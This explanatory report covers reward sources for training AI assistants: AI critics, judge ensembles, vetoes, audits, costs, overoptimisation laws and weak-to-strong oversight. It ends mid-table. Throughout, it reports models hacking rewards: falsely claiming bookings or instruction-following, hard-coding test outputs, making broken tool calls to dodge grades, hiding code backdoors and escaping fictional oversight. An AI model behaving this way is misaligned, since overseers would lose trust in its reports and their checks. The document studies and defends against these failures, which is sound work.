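According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the checkable tasks included mathematics and logic problems with known answers and programming tasks with test suites. For mathematics, science and logic, Moonshot kept only problems of moderate difficulty, because very easy and very hard ones teach a model little. Excluding the very hard problems may also have reduced cheating, which in the experiments on AI judges occurred only on problems that the model being trained could rarely solve.

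A program can check whether K2 followed a simple instruction, such as a word limit, but Moonshot used an AI judge for subtler ones. Moonshot also added a "hack-check layer" to catch answers in which K2 falsely claims to have followed an instruction, but it doesn't report what share of them the layer catches.

Kimi's announcement of K2 cites writing a research report as an example of a task usually considered uncheckable. For such tasks, K2 wrote several answers, then acted as a critic and compared them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Two of the rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, prohibited answers from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why they were good. However, the critic could weigh the rubrics against its own "internal priors", so breaking one of these rules did not automatically disqualify an answer.

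K2 first learned to act as a critic from collections of preferences. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic with K2's latest attempts at checkable tasks, so it could learn about new habits as they developed. For example, if K2 began to write polished but wrong solutions, the known answers would reveal the errors, and the critic could learn to trust polish less.

Ideally, the critic will also trust polish less in a research report, but it can learn one standard for equations and another for essays, and an invented quotation has no close counterpart in a mathematics problem. Training effects often stay within one kind of task. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, for example, general safety data barely changed how the chatbot treated its therapy users. K2 also wrote the answers it judged, so it may have overlooked its own misunderstandings.

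### What Moonshot measured

Moonshot says that the updates ground the critic's subjective judgements in verifiable data and make alignment "robust and scalable". But it compared the finished K2 with rival models, not with a version of K2 trained with a fixed critic, so the effect of the updates is unknown.

K2's open-ended answers were popular. An AI judge preferred them in 85.0% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark, and more than 3,000 votes on LMSYS Arena (also known as Chatbot Arena) placed K2 fifth overall and first among open models. But a policy that had learned to influence its judge might also do well on both measures, because AI judges have often favoured longer answers and Arena users favoured agreement with invalid claims. A test of resistance would compare the critic's verdicts on open-ended answers with careful human verdicts at the start and end of training,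 with and without the updates.

Moonshot admits that K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty, because the rubrics penalise hedging and reward a single clear answer. Feedback from checking mathematics answers may not correct this bias, because a correct solution is not penalised for sounding certain.

Moonshot's report on its next model, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes joint reinforcement learning on text and images, which probably widens the range of work that needs judging. *Reward Engine* (2026) freezes its reward during use, whereas K2's critic changes constantly. Before the freeze, it tests the reward against counterexamples and accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the earlier cases. A frozen reward has known error rates on those cases, but a policy has more time to find flaws that those cases didn't reveal.

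### Two sources, one output

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a similar combination in Omni Thinker, which uses fixed rules alongside rubric-based preferences for dialogue and writing. Using different sources for different tasks lets developers train on more kinds of task. But one source can directly expose another's mistake only if both judge the same output, they have different evidence or weaknesses, and the developer acts when they disagree.

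*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) includes such a comparison in a single verdict. Its verifier checks an agent's claims against the final state of the system and the record of the agent's actions before applying a rubric. If a booking assistant said it had made a reservation, the verifier would look for the reservation before judging the quality of the reply.

Suppose two sources each accept 5% of the policy's wrong outputs. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). But if the reward is 1 when both accept and 0 otherwise, training makes those wrong outputs more common. According to the formula from the first section, a reward of 1 multiplies an output's odds by e^(1/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty for straying from the starting model.

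| Required for a reward | Wrong outputs accepted at the start | After training, β = 0.2 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 5% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Two sources with independent errors | 0.25% | 27% | 98% |
| Two sources with some shared errors | 2% | 75% | 99.8% |

The second source helps a great deal under a strong penalty. Under a weak one it helps very little, even if the two sources are independent at the start, because training can reinforce any outputs that fool both. The Collatz disproof similarly got past two proof checkers by combining unrelated bugs. The table assumes that the policy already produces outputs that fool both sources occasionally.

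### Averages, vetoes and alarms

Whether a disagreement affects training depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose the airline's booking system is down again. An AI judge that reads only the conversation and a program that queries the database each score the assistant's replies.

| Reply | AI judge | Database | Average | Lower score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the flight is booked | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 |
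| Admits the failure | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.3 |

If one reply in five makes the false claim and the reward is the average, GRPO gives that reply an advantage of +2 and each honest reply −0.5, the same as in the first section, where nobody consulted the database. The database gives every reply the same score, which cancels out when GRPO compares the replies. Giving the database 90% of the weight would not change these advantages, because GRPO would rescale the remaining differences. A gain in hearts could also make up for a loss of helpfulness in Meta's three-part reward.

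A veto uses the lower score as the reward, so both replies earn 0, as they did under the database check in the first section. To reward honesty, the developer has to check whether the reply's claim matches the database, not just whether the booking exists.

*Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) uses a veto in training on subjects such as law and medicine. The total reward is

format reward + answer reward + reasoning reward

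where the reasoning reward is zero unless the final answer is correct. Convincing reasoning therefore can't compensate for a wrong answer, though it can still earn extra reward for a lucky guess. Vetoes also reject more good work. If two checkers each accept 86% of correct answers, as the rule-based graders tested by Huang and colleagues did, and their errors are independent, both accept only 74%.

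An alarm leaves the reward unchanged and alerts a person when the gap is large. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag the false booking claim, which the average score of 0.45 hides. If the developer turns the alarm into a penalty, training favours policies that avoid setting it off. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that realistic monitors added during training did worse than idealised monitors of similar accuracy whose errors were random.

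### Judges that share mistakes

An alarm based on disagreement among judges can't detect a mistake they all make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for groups of AI judges and reward models. If two judges both score an answer 8, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and both may have overrated it. The scores are the same in either case, so only outside evidence, such as a database or a known answer, can show which is true.

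Averaging doesn't remove a shared mistake either. Suppose that *J* judges have errors of equal variance, with an average correlation of ρ between them. The average of their scores is then as reliable as the average of

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four real judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. By this formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another AI model's scores, and that model's own random mistakes look like an error shared by all the judges. But Kohli (2026), whom they cite, came to a similar conclusion about a panel of nine judges, which was worth about two votes.

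A group of judges still helps a little. Afrin and Shihab had five judges score 32 answers that a very small model had written to each of 120 school mathematics problems. For about 37% of the problems, at least one of the answers was correct. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for a typical single judge. Ranking answers by the lowest of their five scores, which lets any one judge veto an answer, raised this to 10.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

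Vetoes worked better in older experiments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) used groups of small reward models to choose among up to 12,500 answers per prompt, and scored the chosen answers with a separate "gold" reward model. When 25% of the training labels were wrong, stronger selection by the average score eventually made the answers worse. This didn't happen when selection used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement between the models. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced the problem but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Vetoes may have helped in this experiment and not in the newer one because the selection was much stronger.

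According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion, finding that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the models in a group shared some failures. Groups whose models already differed before they were trained to predict preferences worked better than groups whose models differed only in that last stage. A developer who trains five copies of one model on the same preferences will therefore get less protection than five independent models would provide.

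### When the true reward can be recovered

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out when an agent can learn the true reward from signals that may be false. In their model, an agent moves between states that each have a true reward from 0 to 1, but it sees only an observed reward, which may be corrupt. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

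If the robot has only this signal and the corruption can take any form, no strategy is reliable. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the robot observes the same rewards. The robot behaves identically in both worlds, so its average true rewards add up to 1, and doing well in one means doing badly in the other. It can't tell whether the high reading in the shower is false and the low reading for baking a cake is true, or the reverse.

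Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which an agent knows that only a few states are corrupt and tries to allow for this, but still does almost as badly as possible. The agent can see each state's reward only from that state, so it can't check a false reading against observations from other states.

The robot can do better if it can learn about the shower from somewhere else, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen. Let *q* be the largest number of vantage points that could be corrupt. If the agent can reach every vantage point, it can recover all the true rewards when each state is visible from either

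- at least one vantage point known to be safe, or
- more than 2*q* vantage points.

Three sources are enough if at most one is corrupt, because the two sound ones agree and outvote it. With only two, a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong.

The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the observer is, not on what it observes, and that uncorrupted observers are always right. This is plausible for the robot, whose sensor works again once the robot leaves the shower. But an invented quotation is part of the answer and may fool every judge who reads it, so we can't treat feedback sources as vantage points and conclude that three judges are enough if at most one is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues say that a supervisor's misjudgements probably call for different assumptions.

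Training also undermines the limit on *q*, because it rewards outputs that fool enough judges to win the vote. Adding a judge also increases *q* if it has the same blind spot as all the others.

A more realistic goal is to have one setting where feedback is known to be safe. Everitt and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing the agent "back in the lab", where a supervisor carefully evaluates situations it has met elsewhere. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a random audit by someone who has the full logs and enough time, and who doesn't rely on the usual judge's verdict.

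### Random audits

If a behaviour appears in a share *s* of outputs, a random sample of *n* outputs contains no example of it with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that appears in 2% of outputs, an audit of 150 has a 4.8% chance (0.98¹⁵⁰) of containing no example and about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every example. The probability falls to 78% if the auditor recognises half of them, and to 26% if the auditor recognises only one in ten. A larger sample can make up for an auditor who sometimes overlooks the behaviour, but not for one who never recognises it, such as an auditor who has only the transcript to check for false booking claims.

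Rare behaviour needs larger samples. For a 95% chance of catching a behaviour present in a share *s* of outputs, the developer needs to sample about 3/*s* outputs, or 3,000 if the share is 0.1%. A chatbot that encourages 2% of its therapy users would reach that rate if therapy made up 5% of its conversations. If the developer sampled therapy conversations separately, 150 would again be enough, but it would only know to do this if it already suspected a problem there. Outputs on which the sources disagree also deserve extra attention because problems may be more common among them, but they can't replace the random sample, which may also include mistakes that every source shares.

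Developers could also deter cheating by auditing outputs and subtracting a penalty from the reward when they find a cheat. If a cheat gains 1 point and auditors check 1% of outputs, the penalty has to exceed 100 points for cheating to lose points on average, or 200 if auditors recognise only half the cheats. GRPO would largely cancel such a penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight otherwise equal answers, one penalised answer gets an advantage of −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 10 points or 1,000. The algorithm Moonshot used for K2 subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A large penalty would therefore keep its size, but it would occasionally cause very large updates.

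It is safer to keep audit results out of the reward and use them to decide whether to stop training or repair a source, because the policy then gets no direct reward for fooling the auditor. But a developer who keeps retraining until an audit finds nothing still selects for behaviour the auditor misses, although much more slowly than reinforcement learning would.

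## Cost, delay and coverage of the sources compared

The cost and delay of each judgement limit how many outputs a developer can audit. The same limits apply to the source that supplies the reward, since a training run can need millions of judgements. Coverage, the share of an assistant's tasks that a source can judge at all, determines which tasks a developer can train on.

### Paying people

Freelance AI trainers earned an average of $31 an hour in early 2026, according to the *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* from Mercor, which recruits them for AI companies. At that rate, a three-minute judgement like those in Wen and colleagues' reading task costs about $1.55.

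Experts earn more, with Mercor's averaging $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Its advertised rates range from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. An oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026). In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues collected 3,069 judgements from 51 lawyers, who spent about 242 hours on them. The researchers valued this time at $48,500, counting some of it at $1,000 an hour and the rest at $125. Each judgement took about five minutes, valued at about $16. At Mercor's average rate, it would cost about $7.

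Clients pay more than the raters receive. Sacra, which researches companies for investors, puts contractors' pay at 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, so a dollar of pay costs the client about $1.40 to $1.70. The estimates below exclude this markup.

### Paying for AI judges and checkers

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judging 1,000 pairs, each of one answer and one criterion, cost $0.37, $0.84 or $4.11, depending on which of three language models was used. Grading an answer on six criteria therefore costs between 0.2 and 2.5 cents. A specialised "decision model" judged 1,000 pairs for $0.013, but the paper's title describes such models as "wrong in the same places", which would make one a poor second opinion.

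Long documents cost more to grade. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded research reports for an average of $0.27 each. To compare AI judges with people on 12 of those reports, ten PhD-level annotators labelled 3,695 pairs of a report and a criterion, with two labels per pair.

The rater still has to read the answer, so an AI critic adds to the price of a human judgement, perhaps by a few cents. Its main drawback is that it may mislead the rater.

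Test suites cost little to run but a lot to build. Barber and Denain consulted 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter around the start of 2026, and several put the price of one training task, including its grader, at $200 to $2,000. The price per judgement depends on how often developers use each task. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, which makes such tasks, of about $2,400 in computing power per task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize prices computing at $15 per million tokens and expects attempts to grow from about 100,000 tokens to about 500,000 within a year. An attempt of that length would cost $7.50, so $2,400 would pay for 320 of them. Spreading the task's price over 320 attempts gives $0.63 to $6.25 per judgement.

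By this estimate, a verdict from a test suite costs about as much as one from a paid rater, but the price includes the task as well as the grading, and the developer can reuse both in later runs. Some tasks also need a simulated website or application. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and says that OpenAI has bought hundreds, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. A copy used for 200 tasks would add $100 to $1,500 to the cost of each.

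Some of this money goes toward making tasks robust against reward hacking. The interviewees consistently named this robustness as the most important quality of a task, and one said that it takes many rounds of checking. However, Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that fixed nine of 11 exploitable programming tasks for only $3.60.

Proof checking seems to have no published prices. If checking a proof takes one minute on a processor core that rents for five cents an hour, it costs less than a tenth of a cent. That excludes writing the formal statement, which may need an expert.

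### What people ask assistants to do

In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with Claude by what they produced. About a sixth produced code and technical work, about a third produced written deliverables such as reports and presentations, and about another third produced conversational outputs, including explanations (17% of all conversations) and guidance (11%). The figures exclude Claude Code, its programming agent.

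Tests and proofs could therefore settle at most about a sixth of these conversations. The true share is probably lower, because tests don't cover everything that matters about code. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a task's tests while some are better designed than others.

Other ways of counting produce different figures. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) linked 35% of Claude.ai conversations to computer and mathematical occupations, though this probably includes many that explain code or give advice about it. The United Nations University summarises a study of ChatGPT in which only 4.2% of messages involved programming and about another 3% involved mathematical calculation.

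A rubric could plausibly cover written deliverables and explanations, which together make up about half of Claude's conversations. It would not cover roughly a third, including guidance and other requests where a good answer depends on the person asking. For example, a rubric can check that divorce advice mentions custody, but not whether the advice suited the particular couple.

The table combines these figures with those from the earlier cases. "Est." marks figures that are calculated or assumed. The daily figure for user ratings is the 2.5 billion messages a day that UNU gives for ChatGPT, multiplied by the 0.1% reaction rate of Meta's users. The daily figure for paid raters is based on an assumed 23,000 hours of work a day, which is what Mercor's reported $2 million in daily payments would buy at $86 an hour.

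| Source | Price per judgement | Delay | Judgements per day | Coverage (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Almost nothing | Minutes (est.) | 2.5 million (est.) | Any use, but few replies get a rating |
| User behaviour | Almost nothing | Seconds to an hour | Over 400 million for Cursor's Tab | Work done inside the product, such as code |
| Crowd raters | $1.55 (est.) | Hours to days (est.) | 460,000 (est.) | Most uses that need no expertise |
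| Expert raters | $7–16 (est.) | Days (est.) | 280,000 (est.) | Most uses |
| Raters with AI critics | The rater's price plus a few cents (est.) | As for the rater | As for the rater | Slightly more than the rater alone |
| AI judges | 0.2–2.5 cents; $0.27 for a long report | Seconds | 4 million with 800 parallel requests (est.) | About two-thirds, with a reference answer or rubric |
| Test suites | $0.63–6.25 (est.) | A minute, once built (est.) | 1.4 million on 1,000 cores (est.) | At most a sixth |
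| Proof checkers | Under 0.1 cents (est.) | A minute (est.) | 1.4 million on 1,000 cores (est.) | A small part of that sixth |
| Delayed outcomes | Cents, to look up the result (est.) | A day to a month or more | 1,300 for live forecasts (est.) | Forecasts, and goals such as retention or profit |

The daily figure in the last row counts four forecasts for each of the roughly 320 events that Han and colleagues' live system could score per day. This daily limit does not apply to forecasts of past events.

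### Extending coverage with rubrics and formal statements

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a checkable problem as the simplest kind of rubric, with "matches the known answer" as its only criterion. Adding criteria extends the same reward to work that has no single right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a method that collects criteria for each question from web pages. The survey also reports that training on a mixture of checkable problems and rubric-graded questions worked better than training on either alone.

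Rubrics can be expensive or almost free. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing 3,108 rubrics, at about $29.50 each. OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics for the same project at two cents each. Cheaper rubrics can make training worse, though. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy trained on rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on a medical test, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one.

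Rubrics lose more resistance when their criteria leave more to interpretation. A program that compares two numbers ignores the surrounding prose, but a person or model has to read it to decide whether an answer "explains the risks clearly". That allows the exploits that Wang and colleagues list for rubric-based training, such as flattery, self-praise and padding. A better judge helps, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that, before any training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of the science criteria it judged, compared with 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. But a better judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric omits. Randomly leaving out criteria, as Yang and colleagues propose in *Rubric Dropout*, at least adds little cost, because it needs no extra calls to the judge.

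Formalisation extends coverage by translating a claim into a language that a proof checker can read. The checker is still as hard to influence, but the translation may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an automatic system that translated answers into Lean and then tried to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15 in every 100 answers it accepted were wrong. Huang and colleagues found precision above 99% for ordinary rule-based graders on mathematics with known answers. People also make mistakes when they write formal statements. An audit of five benchmarks reported 4,833 problems, from trivially true statements to unprovable ones, although it confirmed only 398 of them mechanically.

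### Judging a million outputs

The next table applies the prices and speeds above to a developer's hypothetical set of a million outputs, all of a kind that every source could judge.

| Source | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Almost nothing | Minutes, but users rate only about 1,000 |
| User behaviour | Almost nothing | About an hour, at Tab's volume of traffic |
| Crowd raters | $1.6 million | 2 days |
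| Expert raters | $7–16 million | 3.6 days |
| Raters with AI critics | $1.6 million with crowd raters | 2 days |
| AI judge, six criteria | $2,200–25,000 | About 6 hours |
| Test suites | $0.6–6.3 million | 17 hours, after someone builds 3,125 tasks |
| Proof checker | About $800 | 17 hours, after someone writes the statements |
| Delayed outcomes | Tens of thousands of dollars | Over 2 years for live forecasts |

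The times for paid raters are optimistic because they assume a workforce as large as Mercor's entire pool of experts. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that they could find experts easily enough but struggled to manage them and check their work, including whether the experts were secretly using language models.

Judging costs matter less when the outputs are expensive to generate. If each output is a long agent session that costs $7.50, generating the million outputs costs $7.5 million, and using an AI judge at 0.2 cents per output instead of one at 2.5 cents saves about 0.3% of that. Short chat replies cost far less to generate, so judging them can be a large part of the total cost.

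If an AI judge grades every output for $25,000 and experts audit a random 3,000 at $16 each, the audit costs $48,000 and the total is $73,000, less than half a percent of what experts would charge to judge every output. An audit of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that occurs in one in 1,000 outputs.

But the AI judge still supplies every reward, so this audit can reveal a fault without stopping the policy from learning it. Preventing that costs much more. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing their deliberately flawed checker with a correct one at regular intervals. When they used the correct checker every tenth step, policies that would have stopped improving were only delayed. Preventing the worst collapses required it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the pattern that the flawed checker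 rewarded. If experts replaced the correct checker, they would judge 100,000 outputs for $1.6 million at every tenth step, or 500,000 outputs for $8 million at every second step. These intervals come from arithmetic problems with planted errors, so another task might need correct checks more or less often.

Choosing which outputs the experts see may reduce the cost. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which a model's own most common answer served as the reference. Buying true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

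### Whether coverage costs resistance

Proof checkers and user ratings fit the claim that resistance and coverage trade off. A proof checker evaluates only formal steps, so tone can't affect its result and it can't judge a cover letter. Users can rate cover letters, recipes and jokes, but a pleasant tone can raise any of these ratings. Any source that judges ordinary prose has to respond to its wording, which the policy controls.

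Rule-based mathematics graders are hard to fool but miss correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested one that recognised only 47% of correct answers to general science questions. AI judges usually recognise more but are easier to fool. xVerify is an exception, because it resisted exploitation in training and one version recognised 78% of the correct answers that a rule-based grader had rejected.

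Coverage can improve at almost no cost. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics graders, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on formats it was meant to handle. Ignoring stray spaces would fix some of these failures without making the grader accept wrong answers. Other kinds of leniency are riskier. The same audit found a grader that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

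Narrow coverage doesn't guarantee that a source resists influence if it checks only part of what people want. Test suites and kept edits both cover mainly code, but agents have hard-coded expected results to pass tests, and Composer avoided bad grades by making broken tool calls.

A developer with a larger budget can buy some resistance to influence without giving up coverage. Experts can judge much of what users rate and are harder to target, but each judgement costs several dollars. GPT-OSS-120B can apply the same rubrics as GPT-4o-mini and resists exploitation better, but Mahmoud and colleagues say it is substantially more expensive to run, which is partly why developers still use weaker judges. The trade-off between resistance and coverage is therefore sharpest among the cheapest sources.

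Better evidence, such as access to the airline's database, can also make an AI judge of booking conversations harder to fool without reducing the number of conversations it can judge.

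## Whether resistance lasts as the trained system grows more capable

Most of the error rates in these cases describe one source evaluating one policy, and policies keep improving. A developer can give users and paid raters more time, better evidence or an AI critic, but their own ability stays roughly fixed. In Wen and colleagues' study, training even a small model made raters accept more wrong answers. AI judges and critics can improve alongside the policy, because a developer can swap in a newer model. Test suites and proof checkers stay the same until somebody repairs them.

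When feedback comes from real-world outcomes, a system can't change a thermometer reading by becoming more persuasive, but as it grows more capable it has more ways to change the outcomes it can reach. A forecaster may get better at inferring answers from the choice of questions, and an agent rewarded for profit could learn to invent rival bids that suppliers find more convincing.

### Over-optimising a reward model

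A policy is over-optimised once further training raises its reward but lowers the quality that the reward is meant to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens in RLHF. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the labels. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

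They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

*d*(*a* − *bd*) when the proxy picked the best of *n* answers,

*d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) in reinforcement learning.

Here *a* describes how quickly quality rises at first, and *b* how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. If *a* is 1, *b* is 0.2 and the proxy picks the best answer, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5 and falls to zero when *d* is 5. Halving *b* doubles both the peak and the distance at which it occurs. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so they could withstand more optimisation.

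In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the size of the policy barely mattered. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. But the researchers compared only these two sizes, and they warned that their formulas might fail for a policy capable of actively manipulating the proxy. In a coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found more reward hacking in the larger of two models, with a score of 0.48 at 7 billion parameters and 0.65 at 14 billion.

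The gold model's outputs also counted as correct by definition, so the curves measure only errors in imitating a feedback source and exclude the source's own mistakes. A larger reward model would reproduce a fooled rater's judgments more accurately, just as P[Love] accurately predicted hearts for unhelpful replies.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy does not always produce the rise and fall these formulas describe. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer equally does no harm.

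### More feedback and fresh feedback

If raters can't become more able, a developer might collect more of their judgements. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this helps. In their model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed true qualities with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the gain in true quality can't exceed roughly

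σ√(2 × min(*K*, log(*pM*)))

where *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This limit holds however the developer turns the comparisons into a reward. The best *K* is about log(*pM*), because a smaller one wastes feedback and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising *K* by only 2.3. If *p* is ignored, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the limit by 41%.

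The square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. As in the earlier work, a large reward model supplied the judgements, so the experiments did not test what happens when a policy influences human judges.

A developer can also collect new judgements on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues predicted that dividing the same total *d* among *k* rounds would add *bd* log *k* to the final score, so going from four rounds to 16 would add only as much as going from one to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with small models. Over-optimisation tended to shrink as the reward models improved, but most methods gained less after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model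 on the judgements from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Some policies never recovered from habits learned in early rounds, which is a reason to start with a good source rather than plan to correct it later.

### A weaker model overseeing a stronger one

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has rating *G* in a game and the model trying to get past it has rating *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

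1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Each model received two ratings per game, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent has a 1 in 11 chance of winning. The researchers plotted both ratings against the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a measure of general ability.

| Game | Aim of the overseen model | What improved with general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
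|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid being identified by five villagers | Both skills, detection faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win over a judge | Judging | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide malicious behaviour in a program | Both skills, evasion faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Monitoring | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is in general ability, and the estimates allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have a 70% chance of success will both succeed 49% of the time. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so the much higher figure for debate overstates its advantage over the others.

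The table suggests that an overseer can improve faster than its opponent and still usually lose when the capability gap is large. The exact percentages are less reliable because they come from lines fitted to the ratings. In the actual Backdoor Code games, even the strongest models barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. More capable models wrote working backdoors more often but did not hide them better. Engels and colleagues prompted the models to evade oversight rather than training them to, so the study can't show how much worse an overseer would do if it supplied the training reward.

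### Why checking might stay easier

The main reason to think a weaker evaluator can keep up is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that 89 × 97 works takes one multiplication, which is no harder if a far more capable system found the numbers. A proof checker likewise applies the same rules to each step whether a student or a superhuman mathematician wrote the proof.

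According to *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), false claims are easy to detect when they violate syntax, arithmetic, cited evidence, a formal specification or well-indexed facts, but checking is not easier in general. A person can confirm a reported bug by running the program on one input, but confirming that a program has no security hole means ruling out a failure on every input. The argument is therefore strong for a booking that appears in a database but weak for a research report whose main fault is an omission.

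Stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 AI models as checkers of answers from 15 models. The checkers accepted most correct answers regardless of which model wrote them, but rejected far fewer wrong answers from stronger models, partly because those models made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern in the steps of difficult mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three checkers in one comparison, marked most steps as correct and could not identify the errors in the stronger models' work.

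A stronger policy may still get fewer wrong answers past the judge overall, because it makes fewer mistakes. But these studies tested finished models, and training against the judge would reward any wrong answers the judge accepts.

### One weakness is enough

Checking one given answer is therefore a misleading comparison for training, where the policy determines which answers the evaluator sees. The evaluator has to reject every kind of wrong answer, because the policy needs only one kind that passes. If an evaluator has 50 possible weaknesses and the developer has an independent 98% chance of closing each, the chance that none remains is only 36% (0.98⁵⁰).

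A more capable judge may not escape this problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that judges that reason before answering did consistently better than others on fixed tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when developers optimised a policy against them. Newer judges do seem to lose old weaknesses. The latest Qwen judge that Lyu and colleagues audited accepted almost no empty answers, but other researchers had already published such tricks, so this result doesn't show how newer judges would handle tricks that a policy discovers in training.

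Blocking the judge's most obvious weakness can also leave open the one the policy exploits. Lyu and colleagues repeated four training runs with one pattern blocked. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had been exploiting a different pattern and continued to do so.

### Exploits against repairs

Developers can look for weaknesses before the policy exploits them. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one AI agent tries to cheat a checker, a second patches whatever the first exploits, and a test with an honest solution guards against patches that are too strict. Both agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, but the patches also worked against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pro's rate of successful cheating fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench, a set of program-optimisation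 tasks, and from 39% to 17% on 77 varied command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. The KernelBench tasks share one checker, so each repair applies to all of them.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extended the method and tested it against newer models. The researchers first moved the checker into a separate environment that receives only the agent's output files. GPT-5.6 Luna then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, succeeded per attempt when told to cheat and when working honestly.

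| State of the tasks | Cheating, checker hidden | Cheating, checker visible | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
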